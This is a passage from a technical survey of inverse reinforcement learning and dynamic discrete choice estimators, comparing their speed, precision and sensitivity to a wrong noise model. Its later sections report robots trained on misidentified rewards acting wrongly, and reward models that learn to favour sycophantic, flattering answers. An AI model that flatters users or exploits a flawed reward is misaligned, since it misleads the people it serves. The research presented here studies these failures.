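Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller found in 1993 that an estimator could skip most of the planning. The Bellman equation is hard to solve because the best policy is unknown. But the data already show what the agent does, and the value of following a known policy is the solution to a set of linear equations. With β = 1, they are

$$V(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big[R(s,a) - \ln \pi(a \mid s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]\Big].$$

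The term $-\ln \pi(a \mid s)$ is the average taste shock for action $a$ when the agent picks it. An agent picks an unattractive action only when that action's shock is unusually high, so the average is 2.30 for an action with a probability of 10% and 0.11 for one with 90%. At the roundabout with three equal exits, the average is ln 3, the same bonus that the soft Bellman equation gives.

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of $K$ features, such as minutes and tolls. The *Hotz–Miller estimator*, also called the conditional choice probability estimator, then works as follows:

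1. Estimate the probability of each action in each state from the observed frequencies, and estimate the transition probabilities.
2. For each feature, solve one set of linear equations to find its expected discounted total after each action. Solve one more set for the taste shocks.
3. Search for the weights that make the observed choices most likely. The Q-values for any weights are just weighted sums of the stored totals.

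With ten features, the estimator solves eleven sets of equations, however many candidates it considers. Oğuz and Bray stress that this saving depends on the reward being linear in its parameters. If the reward is a neural network, the estimator has to solve a set of equations for each candidate. It still avoids searching for the best policy, so each candidate takes less computation than in the nested fixed point method.

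The Hotz–Miller estimator loses precision because it uses rough frequencies as the agent's true probabilities. Suppose a junction has two equally attractive exits but appears only once in the data. The estimated policy always takes the same exit, so the estimated benefit of choosing according to taste is zero, when it should be ln 2, or 0.69 units. That error affects the estimated value of every road that leads to the junction.

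Sharma, Kitani and Groeger (2017) brought the method to IRL in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Choice Probabilities*, inverting one matrix at the start instead of planning at every step. On standard benchmarks, their version was up to five times as fast as maximum entropy IRL and recovered rewards of similar quality, provided there were enough demonstrations to estimate the choice probabilities well.

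### Iterating back to full precision

Victor Aguirregabiria and Pedro Mira (2002) removed the loss of precision with the *nested pseudo-likelihood* estimator. It begins with choice probabilities estimated from the data, calculates the values they imply, and estimates the reward. It then uses that reward to improve the choice probabilities, and repeats. In effect, it swaps the two loops of the nested fixed point method, searching over rewards in the inner loop and taking one step of policy iteration in the outer loop.

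The method works because small errors in a near-optimal policy barely change the value of following it. Suppose two exits are equally good and the agent takes each half the time. The benefit from taste shocks is then 0.693. Using a probability of 0.6 instead of 0.5 gives 0.673, so an error of 0.1 in the probability changes the value by only 0.02. An error of 0.01 would change it by 0.0002.

Rawat and Rust explain that in large samples, noise in the initial probabilities does not affect the precision of the estimated reward. Repeating the steps helps in smaller samples. If the process converges, it gives the same estimate as the nested fixed point method applied to the same choices, usually with fewer rounds of policy iteration.

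The advantage of full maximum likelihood depends on the amount of data. O'Briant describes a 2021 comparison by Sanghvi and colleagues in which the estimators performed about equally well with many demonstrations, but the nested fixed point method performed better with few.

*Sequential Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Heterogeneity* (2026) further reduces the computation in each round by stopping the inner solver after a fixed number of iterations instead of running it to an exact solution. It also allows for differences between agents that the analyst cannot observe, so it covers one kind of persistent preference noise.

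### The dispute over constrained optimisation

Che-Lin Su and Kenneth Judd (2012) proposed dropping the inner loop. Their estimator searches for the reward and Q-values together, with the Bellman equation as a constraint. The equation has to hold only at the end of the search, so the computer doesn't spend time solving it exactly for rewards it will reject. They reported that this was much faster than the nested fixed point method.

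Iskhakov and colleagues replied in 2016 that the comparison had used a slow version of the nested fixed point method, which solved the inner problem by successive approximations with γ close to 1. According to Rawat and Rust, the two methods take about as long when the inner loop uses policy iteration, and the nested fixed point method is faster on test problems with large samples. Rust is not neutral, since he invented the nested fixed point method and co-wrote the reply. But the objection is sound, because the number of passes successive approximation needs rises steeply as γ approaches 1.

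Oğuz and Bray (2026) ran a separate test on a harder problem, in which the reward included a neural network. Constrained optimisation finished far sooner than the nested fixed point method, but its estimates were poor. The best of its 600 runs explained 58% of the variation in the true cost function, compared with 98% for the best nested fixed point run. Constrained optimisation adds an unknown and a constraint for each of the 540 states, which seems to have made good solutions hard to find.

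### Computing the future only once

Oğuz and Bray's own estimator, which they call *unnested*, extends the saving of the Hotz–Miller method to rewards of any form. Let $u$ be the average reward in each state under the observed policy, including the taste shocks, and let $F$ be the matrix of transition probabilities under that policy. Then $V = u + \gamma F V$. Any weighted sum of the values, with weights $w$, satisfies

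$$w \cdot V = \lambda \cdot u, \qquad \text{where} \quad \lambda = w + \gamma F^{\top}\lambda.$$

If $w$ puts all its weight on one starting state, λ gives the expected discounted number of visits to each state from there. Suppose the commuter takes the motorway on 73% of mornings and γ is 0.9. Starting from home, λ is 1 for home and 0.66 for the junction, so the value of being at home is $u(\text{home}) + 0.66\,u(\text{junction})$. This formula holds for every reward function, so the computer has to find λ only once.

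The observed log-odds between two actions should equal the difference in their Q-values, which gives one equation for every pair of actions in every state. The estimator combines these equations into a small number of randomly weighted sums, slightly more than there are unknown parameters. It calculates λ for each sum, then finds the reward that comes closest to satisfying them all. Random weights discard some information, so a second version chooses the weights using the first estimate. Oğuz and Bray prove that this version is as statistically efficient as maximum likelihood when the transition probabilities are known.

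They tested the estimators on a simulated grocery store that decides how much stock to order. A small neural network represented the cost of holding stock, and the data contained about 1.07 million decisions. Searches with neural networks often get stuck on poor solutions. About 80% of the runs were at least 50% less accurate than the best run of their kind, so Oğuz and Bray recommend at least 21 starting points. These are the results for the version with 5,400 states, with times for one of the search algorithms:

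| Estimator | Time, one start | Time, 21 starts | Variation in true cost explained by best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested fixed point | 5.0 days | 105 days | 95.4% |
| Hotz–Miller type | 5.1 days | 108 days | 97.4% |
| Hotz–Miller type, faster solver | 3.2 days | 66 days | 98.6% |
| Unnested | 15 minutes | 22 minutes | 97.7% |

The computers stopped any run after seven days, so the table understates the times for the slower methods and perhaps their accuracy too. Across all experiments, the unnested estimator was 435 to 7,575 times as fast as the nested fixed point method from a single start. The gain would be much smaller for a linear reward, because the Hotz–Miller estimator already solves its equations only once in that case.

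The simulated store manager had Gumbel shocks, as the estimators assumed, so the experiment measures speed and precision under a correct noise model. But the unnested method could also reduce the computation needed for other noise models. Its theory allows any smooth, known shock distribution that gives every value some probability, and it uses that distribution only to convert the observed frequencies into differences in value and average shocks. With normal shocks, the method would therefore compute the difficult integrals once per state, instead of repeating them for every candidate.

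### Too many states to list

All these methods store a value for each state. When there are too many states for that, an estimator can use a neural network with weights φ to approximate the Q-values. The *Bellman error* measures how far $Q_\phi$ is from satisfying the soft Bellman equation. A method called SEES, by Yao Luo and Peijun Sang, chooses the reward parameters θ and the network weights together by maximising

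$$\ln L(\theta,\phi) - \lambda \cdot \text{(mean squared Bellman error)}.$$

The penalty λ sets how much a violation of the Bellman equation counts against the fit. As the data grow, the network must grow at a suitable rate for the estimate to approach the truth.

A small Bellman error doesn't guarantee accurate values. Rawat and Rust give the bound

$$\max|V - V_\phi| \le \frac{\text{largest Bellman error}}{1-\gamma},$$

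so with γ = 0.9997 the values could be wrong by about 3,300 times the Bellman error. In the simplest case this is harmless, because adding the same constant to every state's value leaves the agent's choices unchanged. Errors that differ between states do distort the estimated reward.

### Learning from observed transitions

The Bellman equation also requires the transition probabilities, which are hard to model when a state is, say, the text of a novel's latest chapter. *Temporal-difference* methods avoid modelling them by comparing the predicted value of each recorded state with the reward received there plus the discounted predicted value of the state that followed.

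Simply minimising the squared differences would give the wrong answer, because the next state is partly random. Suppose the motorway is equally likely to be clear, worth 2, or jammed, worth −2, and there is no discounting. If an estimator assigns these states the values $x$ and $-x$, its squared error is $(2-x)^2$ on the road and $x^2$ when predicting the trip beforehand. The sum is smallest at $x = 1$, so the estimator would halve the difference in value between a clear road and a jam.

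Karun Adusumilli and Dita Eckardt (2025) avoid this bias by combining temporal differences with the Hotz–Miller approach. They approximate the discounted total of each feature by a weighted sum of simple functions of the state and action, choosing the weights so that the prediction errors are uncorrelated with those functions. With 50 functions, this requires solving one set of 50 linear equations, regardless of the number of states. A final correction protects the reward estimate from small errors in these approximations.

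In Rawat and Rust's view, the nested fixed point and pseudo-likelihood estimators are more precise than temporal differences if the analyst knows the correct formula for the transition probabilities, because they use that knowledge, but their performance declines as the transition model becomes more complex, until temporal differences do better. Adusumilli and Eckardt conjecture that their method has the lowest possible variance when the transition probabilities are unknown. They also propose a more flexible version that works with high-dimensional states but takes more computation.

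GLADIUS, by Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025), uses a second neural network to remove the part of the squared error that comes from chance in the next state. The first network estimates the Q-values, and the second estimates the average value of the next state. GLADIUS measures the chance error from the difference between the second network's prediction and the value of the state that actually followed, then subtracts it. The reward is then the Q-value minus the discounted average value of the next state. To make the reward unique, the analyst must know the reward of one action in each state.

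Their guarantee bounds the error by a term proportional to $1/T$ plus one proportional to $1/N$, where $T$ is the number of optimisation steps and $N$ the number of observations. It assumes that the networks can represent the true functions exactly. Rawat and Rust call it the first of its kind for a method that minimises squared Bellman errors.

Adversarial methods also learn from samples, training one network to act and another to distinguish its behaviour from the expert's. This can produce good imitation without a useful reward. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment by Fu and colleagues with a simulated four-legged robot. A robot trained by ordinary adversarial imitation failed completely after two of its legs were disabled, but one trained with a version designed to separate the reward from the effects of the environment learned a new way to crawl.

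### Classification, then regression

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) splits reward estimation into two standard machine-learning tasks. It starts from the trivial reward $\ln \pi(a \mid s)$, the logarithm of the observed choice probabilities. If the softmax model is right, this reward differs from the true one only by potential shaping. Outside knowledge, such as the reward of one reference action in each state, then determines the shaping.

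The steps are:

1. Train a classifier to predict the agent's action in each state, and take the logarithm of its probabilities.
2. Subtract the known reward of that state's reference action. Treat the result as a reward, and use regression to estimate the Q-values of an agent that always takes the reference action.
3. For each action, subtract the Q-value of the reference action in the same state and add back the known reward.

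Suppose the original commuter follows the soft model with β = 1 and γ = 0.9, and the analyst knows that the side streets have a reward of −20 and the tunnel −15.

| Action | Observed probability | Logarithm | Q-value in step 2 | Recovered reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 73.2% | −0.31 | 28.68 | −10 |
| Side streets | 26.8% | −1.32 | 18.68 | −20 |
| Bridge | 99.3% | −0.01 | 14.99 | −10 |
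| Tunnel | 0.7% | −5.01 | 9.99 | −15 |

For the motorway, step 2 gives −0.31 + 20 + 0.9 × 9.99 = 28.68, since the imaginary agent takes the tunnel afterwards. Step 3 gives 28.68 − 18.68 − 20 = −10, so the calculation recovers the true reward without searching over candidate rewards.

The method also accepts other kinds of outside knowledge, such as the average reward in each state. In experiments it recovered rewards more accurately than DeepPQR, an earlier neural method that relies on data about a single reference action, and it stayed accurate as the number of actions grew. Its error bounds separate the classifier's error from the regression's, so an analyst can see which one to reduce. The table shows why the classifier matters. If the classifier estimated the tunnel's probability at 1.4% instead of 0.7%, the bridge's estimated advantage would fall from 5 to about 4.3.

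An analyst who only wants to compare policies under the same transition probabilities and discount factor can stop after step 1. The log probabilities give the correct difference in value between any two policies, because shaping adds the same amount to both.

### How precise can the estimates be?

Flexible methods make it harder to calculate a valid margin of error. Suppose a city wants to know how much reward the commuter would lose if the tunnel closed. A neural network can estimate the choice probabilities, but smoothing them to reduce variance introduces bias. That bias may shrink more slowly than the random error as the sample grows, so the usual confidence interval could be centred too far from the true loss.

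*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* corrects this with *debiased* estimation. It calculates the quantity of interest from the estimated policy and transitions, then adds a correction based on the error that each recorded trip indicates in that result. Small errors in the policy and transitions then cancel to a first approximation, much as errors in the initial probabilities do in nested pseudo-likelihood.

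With $n$ trajectories, the error in the final answer shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, the confidence interval is valid in large samples, and no method that makes equally weak assumptions has a smaller variance. These results hold under several conditions:

- The agent follows the softmax model with soft values, and the analyst knows γ.
- Every action has at least some minimum probability in every state.
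- The transition probabilities don't change over time.
- The estimates of the policy and the transition-dependent quantities improve quickly enough as the data grow.

The method allows the reward to take any form instead of assuming a simple reward function. However, it relies more heavily on the noise model, because it derives the reward entirely from the logarithms of the choice probabilities.

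*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* makes the opposite choice. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features and that the analyst can plan with known transition probabilities. It also assumes that the data can distinguish every direction in which the weights might change. The estimator looks for the reward under which the expert falls least short of the best possible total, counting an entropy bonus. With $n$ demonstrations, its squared error is roughly

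$$\frac{d_\star}{n},$$

where $d_\star$ is an effective number of features. When moves are certain, the model is correct and β = 1, $d_\star$ equals $d$. The squared error gives more weight to changes that affect behaviour more.

Earlier guarantees for such estimators bounded the gap in fit between the estimated reward and the best available one by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ demonstrations. Going from 100 demonstrations to 10,000 shrinks that bound by a factor of 10 and the new bound by a factor of 100. The new rate is consistent with the $1/\sqrt{n}$ rate for debiased estimates because the new rate is for squared error and the debiased rate is for error before squaring. The new guarantee also applies if the noise model is wrong, with the pseudo-true reward in place of the true one.

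When transitions are deterministic and the model is correct, no estimator can improve on this rate by more than a logarithmic factor. Random transitions create a trade-off between precision and computation. If the motorway was clear on 60 of 100 recorded mornings instead of the expected 50, that chance difference would affect this estimator's result for the commuter's preferences. Maximum likelihood avoids this error by using only the choices made in each state. But its objective can have many local maxima that are not the best solution, while the other estimator's has none. Nobody yet knows whether one method can combine the best precision with a manageable search in this setting.

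### What Google Maps simplified

The road network in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* has about 200 million states. Solving a general set of linear equations of that size would take about $8 \times 10^{24}$ operations, and each destination creates a separate planning problem. The researchers fitted up to 360 million reward parameters to 110 million trips, using 1.4 years of processing time on a single graphics processor, spread over many machines. They made the problem manageable with several simplifications:

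- Moves are certain and there is no discounting. Travel times are fixed predictions, so a driver in the model never meets unexpected traffic.
- The world is split into regions, each with its own reward function, which the computers can fit at the same time.
- Road segments with only one way out are merged with the next segment. Together with a more compact way of storing junctions, this made training 2.7 times as fast.
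- The driver's choices are noisy only for a limited number of steps. After that, the model assumes the best route to the destination.

The last simplification saves computation by limiting how many of the driver's steps are modelled as noisy. With zero noisy steps, the driver makes no errors. With one, the model is Boltzmann choice over hard values, as in Bayesian IRL. With unlimited noisy steps, it is maximum entropy IRL, with soft values throughout. In tests, ten noisy steps gave the most accurate routes, and training was 70% faster than with maximum entropy IRL.

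Without discounting, soft values can also cause a purely numerical problem. They sum over every possible route, including routes that circle the block any number of times, and this sum can be infinite. Suppose a junction has three loops that lead back to it, each with cost $c$. With β = 1, the sum is finite only if $3e^{-c} < 1$, so each loop must cost more than ln 3, or about 1.1 units. Maximum entropy training became unstable when the costs came close to zero. Limiting the number of noisy steps prevents this problem.

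The table shows the share of driving routes that each model reproduced exactly in the test cities.

| Noise model | Linear reward on road features | Most flexible reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 46.8% |
| Boltzmann choice over hard values | 45.2% | 49.9% |
| Soft values throughout | 45.2% | 50.1% |
| Soft values for a limited number of steps | 45.5% | 50.3% |

Including some noise improved accuracy by about three percentage points, and a more flexible reward added about five. The three noisy models differed in accuracy by at most 0.4 points, and the researchers used a lenient test of statistical significance. They could therefore choose the noise model largely for its speed when recommending routes on a fixed network.

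These results don't show that the three models recover equally accurate rewards. The flexible reward has a separate parameter for every road segment, so it can compensate for errors that have nothing to do with preferences. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked one road as private because of a gate that is never closed. The model corrected this by giving the gated segment a large positive reward, which improves the recommended route but isn't evidence that drivers prefer that segment.

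### The estimators compared

Where an estimator needs the transition probabilities, the analyst can often estimate them from the data first.

| Estimator | Noise assumption | Computation | Statistical efficiency | Needs transition probabilities? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested fixed point | Independent shocks, usually Gumbel | Full planning problem for every candidate | Efficient | Yes |
| Constrained optimisation | Same | One large search with a constraint for each state | Efficient if the search succeeds | Yes |
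| Hotz–Miller | Same | $K+1$ sets of linear equations for a linear reward | Less than efficient | Yes |
| Nested pseudo-likelihood | Same | A few rounds of linear equations and search | Efficient if it converges | Yes |
| Unnested, second version | Independent shocks with a known, smooth distribution | Linear equations solved before each of two searches | Efficient | Yes |
| Neural values (SEES) | Usually Gumbel shocks | One joint search over reward and network | Approaches the truth if the network grows suitably | Yes |
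| Temporal difference | Gumbel shocks | Linear equations whose number doesn't depend on the states | Conjectured efficient when transitions are unknown | No |
| GLADIUS | Gumbel shocks | Two networks trained together | Error bound of order $1/T + 1/N$ | No |
| Classification and regression | Gumbel shocks or entropy bonus | One classifier, then regression | Depends on the accuracy of both steps | No |
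| Debiased estimation | Gumbel shocks or entropy bonus | Flexible estimates plus a correction | Efficient, with error of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ | No |
| Min–max IRL with linear rewards | Entropy bonus | Repeated planning, with no false peaks in the search | Squared error of order $1/n$ | Yes |
| Google Maps method | Soft choice for a limited number of steps, then none | Shortest paths plus a few soft steps per trip | No guarantee | Yes, with certain moves |

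## Do more data and larger models correct a wrong noise model?

More data, larger models and more computation reduce several of the errors in an estimated reward, but not the bias from a wrong noise model. Let $R^*$ be the true reward and $\hat R$ the reward that the computer returns. Three other rewards help to separate the sources of error:

- $R_\dagger$ is the pseudo-true reward, the best fit under the assumed noise model when the data are unlimited and the reward can take any form.
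- $R_m$ is the best fit to unlimited data that a reward model of size $m$ can represent.
- $R_{m,n}$ is the best fit of that size to the $n$ observations the analyst has.

If the analyst has a rule for choosing among rewards that fit equally well, the total error is

$$\hat R - R^* = (\hat R - R_{m,n}) + (R_{m,n} - R_m) + (R_m - R_\dagger) + (R_\dagger - R^*).$$

| Part of the error | Cause | What reduces it |
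|---|---|---|
| Optimisation error, $\hat R - R_{m,n}$ | The search stops before it finds the best fit | More computation |
| Sampling error, $R_{m,n} - R_m$ | The data are limited | More data |
| Approximation error, $R_m - R_\dagger$ | The reward model is too simple | A larger model |
| Misspecification bias, $R_\dagger - R^*$ | The noise model is wrong | A better noise model |

The parts of the error can interact. A larger model has more parameters to estimate, which usually increases the sampling error. Two errors in opposite directions can also partly cancel.

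A larger reward model can also hide a wrong noise model. The commuter chooses the faster route 90% of the time, however much faster it is. A Boltzmann model with a single value per minute fitted this behaviour badly, which could have alerted the analyst. With a separate value for each amount of time saved, the Boltzmann model fits perfectly, but the estimated value is 2.20 whether the commuter saves one minute or five, so the four extra minutes appear to be worth nothing.

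### When the wrong model is more accurate

With little data, an estimator with a wrong noise model can still be the better choice. An estimator's mean squared error is its squared bias plus its variance. Suppose a cheap estimator with a wrong noise model has a bias of 0.3 and a variance of $4/n$. A correct estimator has no bias but a variance of $9/n$, perhaps because it has more parameters to estimate. The cheap one is more accurate when

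$$0.3^2 + \frac{4}{n} < \frac{9}{n}, \qquad \text{or} \quad n < \frac{5}{0.09} \approx 56.$$

If computation is the limiting factor and the correct estimator can process only a tenth of the data in the same time, its variance becomes $90/n$ and the crossover moves to $86/0.09$, or about 956 observations.

| Observations available | Wrong model | Correct model, all the data | Correct model, a tenth of the data |
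|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.170 | 0.180 | 1.800 |
| 100 | 0.130 | 0.090 | 0.900 |
| 1,000 | 0.094 | 0.009 | 0.090 |
| 10,000 | 0.090 | 0.001 | 0.009 |

The crossovers depend heavily on the bias. With a bias of 0.03 instead of 0.3, they would be at about 5,600 and 96,000 observations. The lower-compute estimator can also be more accurate on large data sets if the available computation doesn't grow with the data. A correct estimator limited to 90 observations has an error of 0.10, and the lower-compute estimator has a smaller error once it has more than 400.

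*Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023) gives a statistical example, unrelated to rewards, in which a simplified, wrong model does well. With 5, 50 and 500 observations, its *posterior* (the probability distribution over an unknown quantity after seeing the data) had a similar centre to the correct model's, and its 95% interval always contained the true value. It also took substantially less computation.

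### How the best β depends on the amount of data

The effect of a wrong β also changes with the amount of data. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* with a Bayesian estimator called QVIRL, which assumes Boltzmann choice over hard Q-values. QVIRL estimates a probability distribution over those values and can then calculate the rewards from it without repeated planning.

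One experiment used four values of β to make simulated experts on a grid behave anywhere from randomly to optimally. It ran QVIRL with each of the four values for each expert, using 1, 7 or 15 demonstrations and 30 random seeds. The score compared the probabilities that the expert and the learner gave to the best action. With little data, the learner did best when it assumed the expert was less rational than it was. Overall, a slight underestimate of β seemed to do less harm than an overestimate.

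Ghosal and colleagues also found overestimates of β more harmful than underestimates. Skalse and Abate's theorem that a wrong β only rescales the reward doesn't apply to such small samples, where the prior still matters. QVIRL balances a term for how badly the reward fits the observed actions against a term for how far it departs from the prior, and only the first grows with the number of actions.

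Suppose an analyst's prior for the difference in reward between two routes is normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The true difference is 1 and the true β is 1, so the commuter takes the better route 73% of the time. The table shows the most probable difference after the commuter takes the better route once, and after 10,000 choices split between the routes at the expected rate.

| Assumed β | Difference after one choice | Predicted share for the better route | Difference after 10,000 choices | Predicted share for the better route |
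|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 53% | 2.0 | 73% |
| 1 | 0.40 | 60% | 1.0 | 73% |
| 5 | 0.46 | 91% | 0.2 | 73% |

After 10,000 choices, the three analysts make the same predictions and disagree only about the scale of the reward, as the theorem implies. After one choice, the prior keeps the estimated differences small, so the analyst who assumes β = 5 can't shrink the reward enough to compensate. That analyst predicts a 91% chance of the same choice next time. If the one observed trip had been a mistake, as 27% of trips are, the analyst would have been just as confident about the wrong route.

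A low β therefore keeps the estimate closer to the prior, which makes it less sensitive to chance mistakes. This probably doesn't fully explain QVIRL's results, though. If the prior is accurate and the calculation is exact, the true β gives predictions with the lowest average log loss. An advantage for a lower value may therefore come from QVIRL's approximations or from how the experiment scored the learner. The score also measured how well the learner predicted behaviour, not how accurately it estimated the reward.

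### Growing confidence in the wrong reward

A Bayesian posterior includes a measure of uncertainty, but this doesn't reliably show whether the noise model is wrong. As the data grow, the posterior narrows around the pseudo-true reward, even if that differs from the true reward. For the estimator with a bias of 0.3, a 95% interval extends about $3.9/\sqrt{n}$ on either side of the estimate. If the sampling errors are normal, the interval contains the true value 68% of the time with 100 observations, but only 0.3% of the time with 1,000.

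The interval may also be the wrong width for the pseudo-true reward. For a single unknown number, the posterior variance is about $1/(nV)$, where $V$ is the average curvature of the log-likelihood. The variance of the estimate across repeated samples is about

$$\frac{D}{nV^2},$$

where $D$ measures how much the slope of the log-likelihood varies between samples. With a correct model $D = V$, so the two variances agree. With a wrong one, according to a theorem by Kleijn and van der Vaart that *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) describes, the share of intervals that contain their target can be arbitrarily far from the stated level. The ten commuters with fixed tastes are an example. Treating their 1,000 choices as independent gave a standard error of 0.07 instead of 0.69, because $D$ was a hundred times $V$.

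Good calibration in a simulation doesn't rule out this problem if the simulated agents follow the assumed noise model. Bajgar and colleagues tested QVIRL on 100 random grids, giving it the β that had generated the demonstrations. Its 90% intervals contained the true reward in 90% of states, compared with 52% for AVRIL, an earlier fast method. AVRIL's overconfidence came from its approximations, so better computation could fix it. Neither figure measures how the methods would do with people whose errors aren't Boltzmann.

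### Why good predictions don't confirm the reward

Testing predictions on new data doesn't solve the problem either, because a wrong reward can predict most behaviour correctly. In Steinhardt and Evans's example, a person spends 99 days on boring tasks to reach an important goal. A model that assumes the person enjoys the tasks can predict those days correctly, but if a short cut to the goal appears, the model wrongly predicts that the person will ignore it and carry on with the tasks.

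More data help only if they include such changes or cover each person for long enough to reveal their plans. Steinhardt and Evans point out that internet services tend to have short records of many people rather than complete, long-term records of the same people. Adding many more short records may reveal little about long-term goals.

They warn that a crude model of a person can predict behaviour better than one that gets the person's goal right. Something similar happened with models of language. For years, the models that best predicted the next word treated text as a simple sequence, even though linguists describe sentences as trees of nested phrases.

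Some disagreements about what a person values would remain even if a model predicted their behaviour correctly in every circumstance. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a completely effective treatment existed, perhaps because he expects to relapse. A reward function that assigns value to smoking predicts this correctly. But Bob may not value smoking, and Steinhardt and Evans would expect a helpful assistant not to offer him cigarettes at random moments. One could reply that Bob does value smoking and is wrong about his own preferences. More records of his smoking wouldn't show which view is right.

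### High test accuracy and failed policies

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found that a fitted reward could predict comparisons almost perfectly and still produce useless behaviour. They fitted neural networks to 52,326 comparisons between simulated robot movements, all labelled using the true reward, and then trained robots to maximise either the fitted reward or the true one.

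| Task | Test accuracy of the fitted reward | Success rate with the fitted reward | Success rate with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached the patient's mouth from the front. The fitted reward therefore rose as the spoon moved towards the back of the head, instead of peaking at the mouth. This made little difference to the recorded movements, but the trained robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the head.

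Tien and colleagues then simulated imperfect raters, including some who made Bradley–Terry errors, some who gave too little weight to early events and some who chose the wrong label 10% of the time. The reward models' test accuracy stayed high, but the robots' performance fell sharply. One reward model with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than another that was trained on less data and had 98.5% accuracy. In one test with Bradley–Terry errors, performance appeared to get worse when the number of comparisons rose from 7,140 to 52,326, although the share of wrong labels was almost the same (2.7% and 2.9%).

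A wrong noise model can't explain the failures with Bradley–Terry raters, because the estimator assumed the same formula and β that generated the raters' choices. The more likely cause is that training took the robots into situations the comparisons didn't cover. Tien and colleagues used EPIC to measure the distance between fitted and true rewards, first on the states in the comparisons and then on the states robots visited during training.

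| Reward model | Distance on compared states | Distance on states visited in training |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller network | 0.233 | 0.598 |
| Larger network | 0.210 | 0.707 |
| Labels without errors | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Labels with Bradley–Terry errors | 0.136 | 0.164 |

The larger network and the network trained on noisy labels were both closer to the true reward on familiar states and further from it on new ones. EPIC is an imperfect measure, and these networks were tiny by current standards, but the pattern shows why extra capacity can raise test accuracy without improving behaviour. Among the combinations of task and data size tested, only the feeding task with the largest data set improved steadily as the network grew.

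### Larger reward models for language

Larger language models seem to be less affected by random labelling errors. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) flipped between 0% and 50% of the labels in a set of comparisons, trained two reward models on them, and measured the *margin*, the average difference in reward between the better and the worse answer. The 86-million-parameter model's margin fell by half when 16% of labels were wrong, and the 2-billion-parameter model's when 33% were wrong. The two models also had different architectures, so size may not be the only reason for the difference.

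A margin that falls more slowly is not necessarily more accurate. An estimator that fitted the flipped labels exactly would halve a small reward gap when 25% of labels were flipped, and would halve a large gap at a lower flip rate. Much of the damage in Wu's experiment also did not show up in accuracy, which fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped. With 50% flipped, choosing the highest-scoring of up to 64 answers was no better than choosing at random, even though the chosen answer's score kept rising with the number of candidates.

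Which pairs were flipped mattered as well as how many. Flipping the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal in both models, while flipping the 30% with the largest margins left much of it intact. A model may be able to treat errors on clear cases as exceptions to an otherwise consistent pattern, which could explain why they did less damage even though they seem more misleading.

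Even when the noise model is right, extra comparisons bring diminishing returns. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* proves an upper limit on how much $M$ comparisons can improve the true reward of a language model's answers:

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1+2pM)}.$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the answers' true rewards, and $p$ is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The proof treats those rewards as independent draws from a normal distribution. If $2pM$ is 1,000, doubling the limit would require raising $2pM$ to about a trillion. In experiments, the improvement followed the same square-root-of-a-logarithm pattern for reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters.

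Larger models and more training can also correct mistakes that come from the reward model rather than the raters. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 15 million comparisons derived from votes on the StackExchange forums. At first the models favoured long answers more than the voters did. They were right 82% of the time when voters preferred the longer answer, but only 57% when voters preferred the shorter one. The 57% figure rose with more training, and larger models relied less on length.

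The larger models also became better at spotting deliberate errors and recognising correct answers to factual questions. More training data did not consistently improve results on tests of subjective preference at any model size. Wang and colleagues suggest that some raters in those tests favour long or elaborate answers, while the larger models had learned not to. We can't tell from the votes alone whether this preference is a bias or something the raters really want.

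A judge that scores better on a fixed test doesn't necessarily provide a better training signal. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) used language models as judges to train other models to write stories. Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, but judges that answered directly produced the better writer in seven of eight matched comparisons. Among the direct judges, larger ones produced better writers, even when the judge was already larger than the writer.

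Those results can't show whether size corrects errors in the original labels, because the final assessment came from a 32-billion-parameter judge that Raychev and colleagues had trained on Reddit votes. If voters reward something other than good writing, such as early posting, that judge may have learned the same error.

### Errors that raters share

Adding raters averages out independent errors, but not shared ones such as approving the hacked booking in Dragan's example. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that shared working conditions could also bias many raters in the same way.

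*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses an idealised case with unlimited data and a highly flexible reward model. If raters tend to favour answers that agree with the user over true ones, the fitted reward also favours agreement. A larger model would only reproduce this tendency more accurately.

A less flexible model can do better. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) uses a reward model that scores answers on a fixed list of criteria, which makes it less able to learn a bias that the list doesn't cover. The restriction doesn't help with a bias that is on the list. The fitted model gave a positive weight to flattering the user, even though the written principles behind the labels discouraged it. The paper suggests fixing the signs of such weights in advance, which requires the developer to know which tendencies are mistakes.

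### Could a larger model learn how people make mistakes?

More data and larger models are more likely to help if developers use them to improve the noise model. Developers could train a model on how people behave in many situations instead of assuming a formula such as Boltzmann choice.

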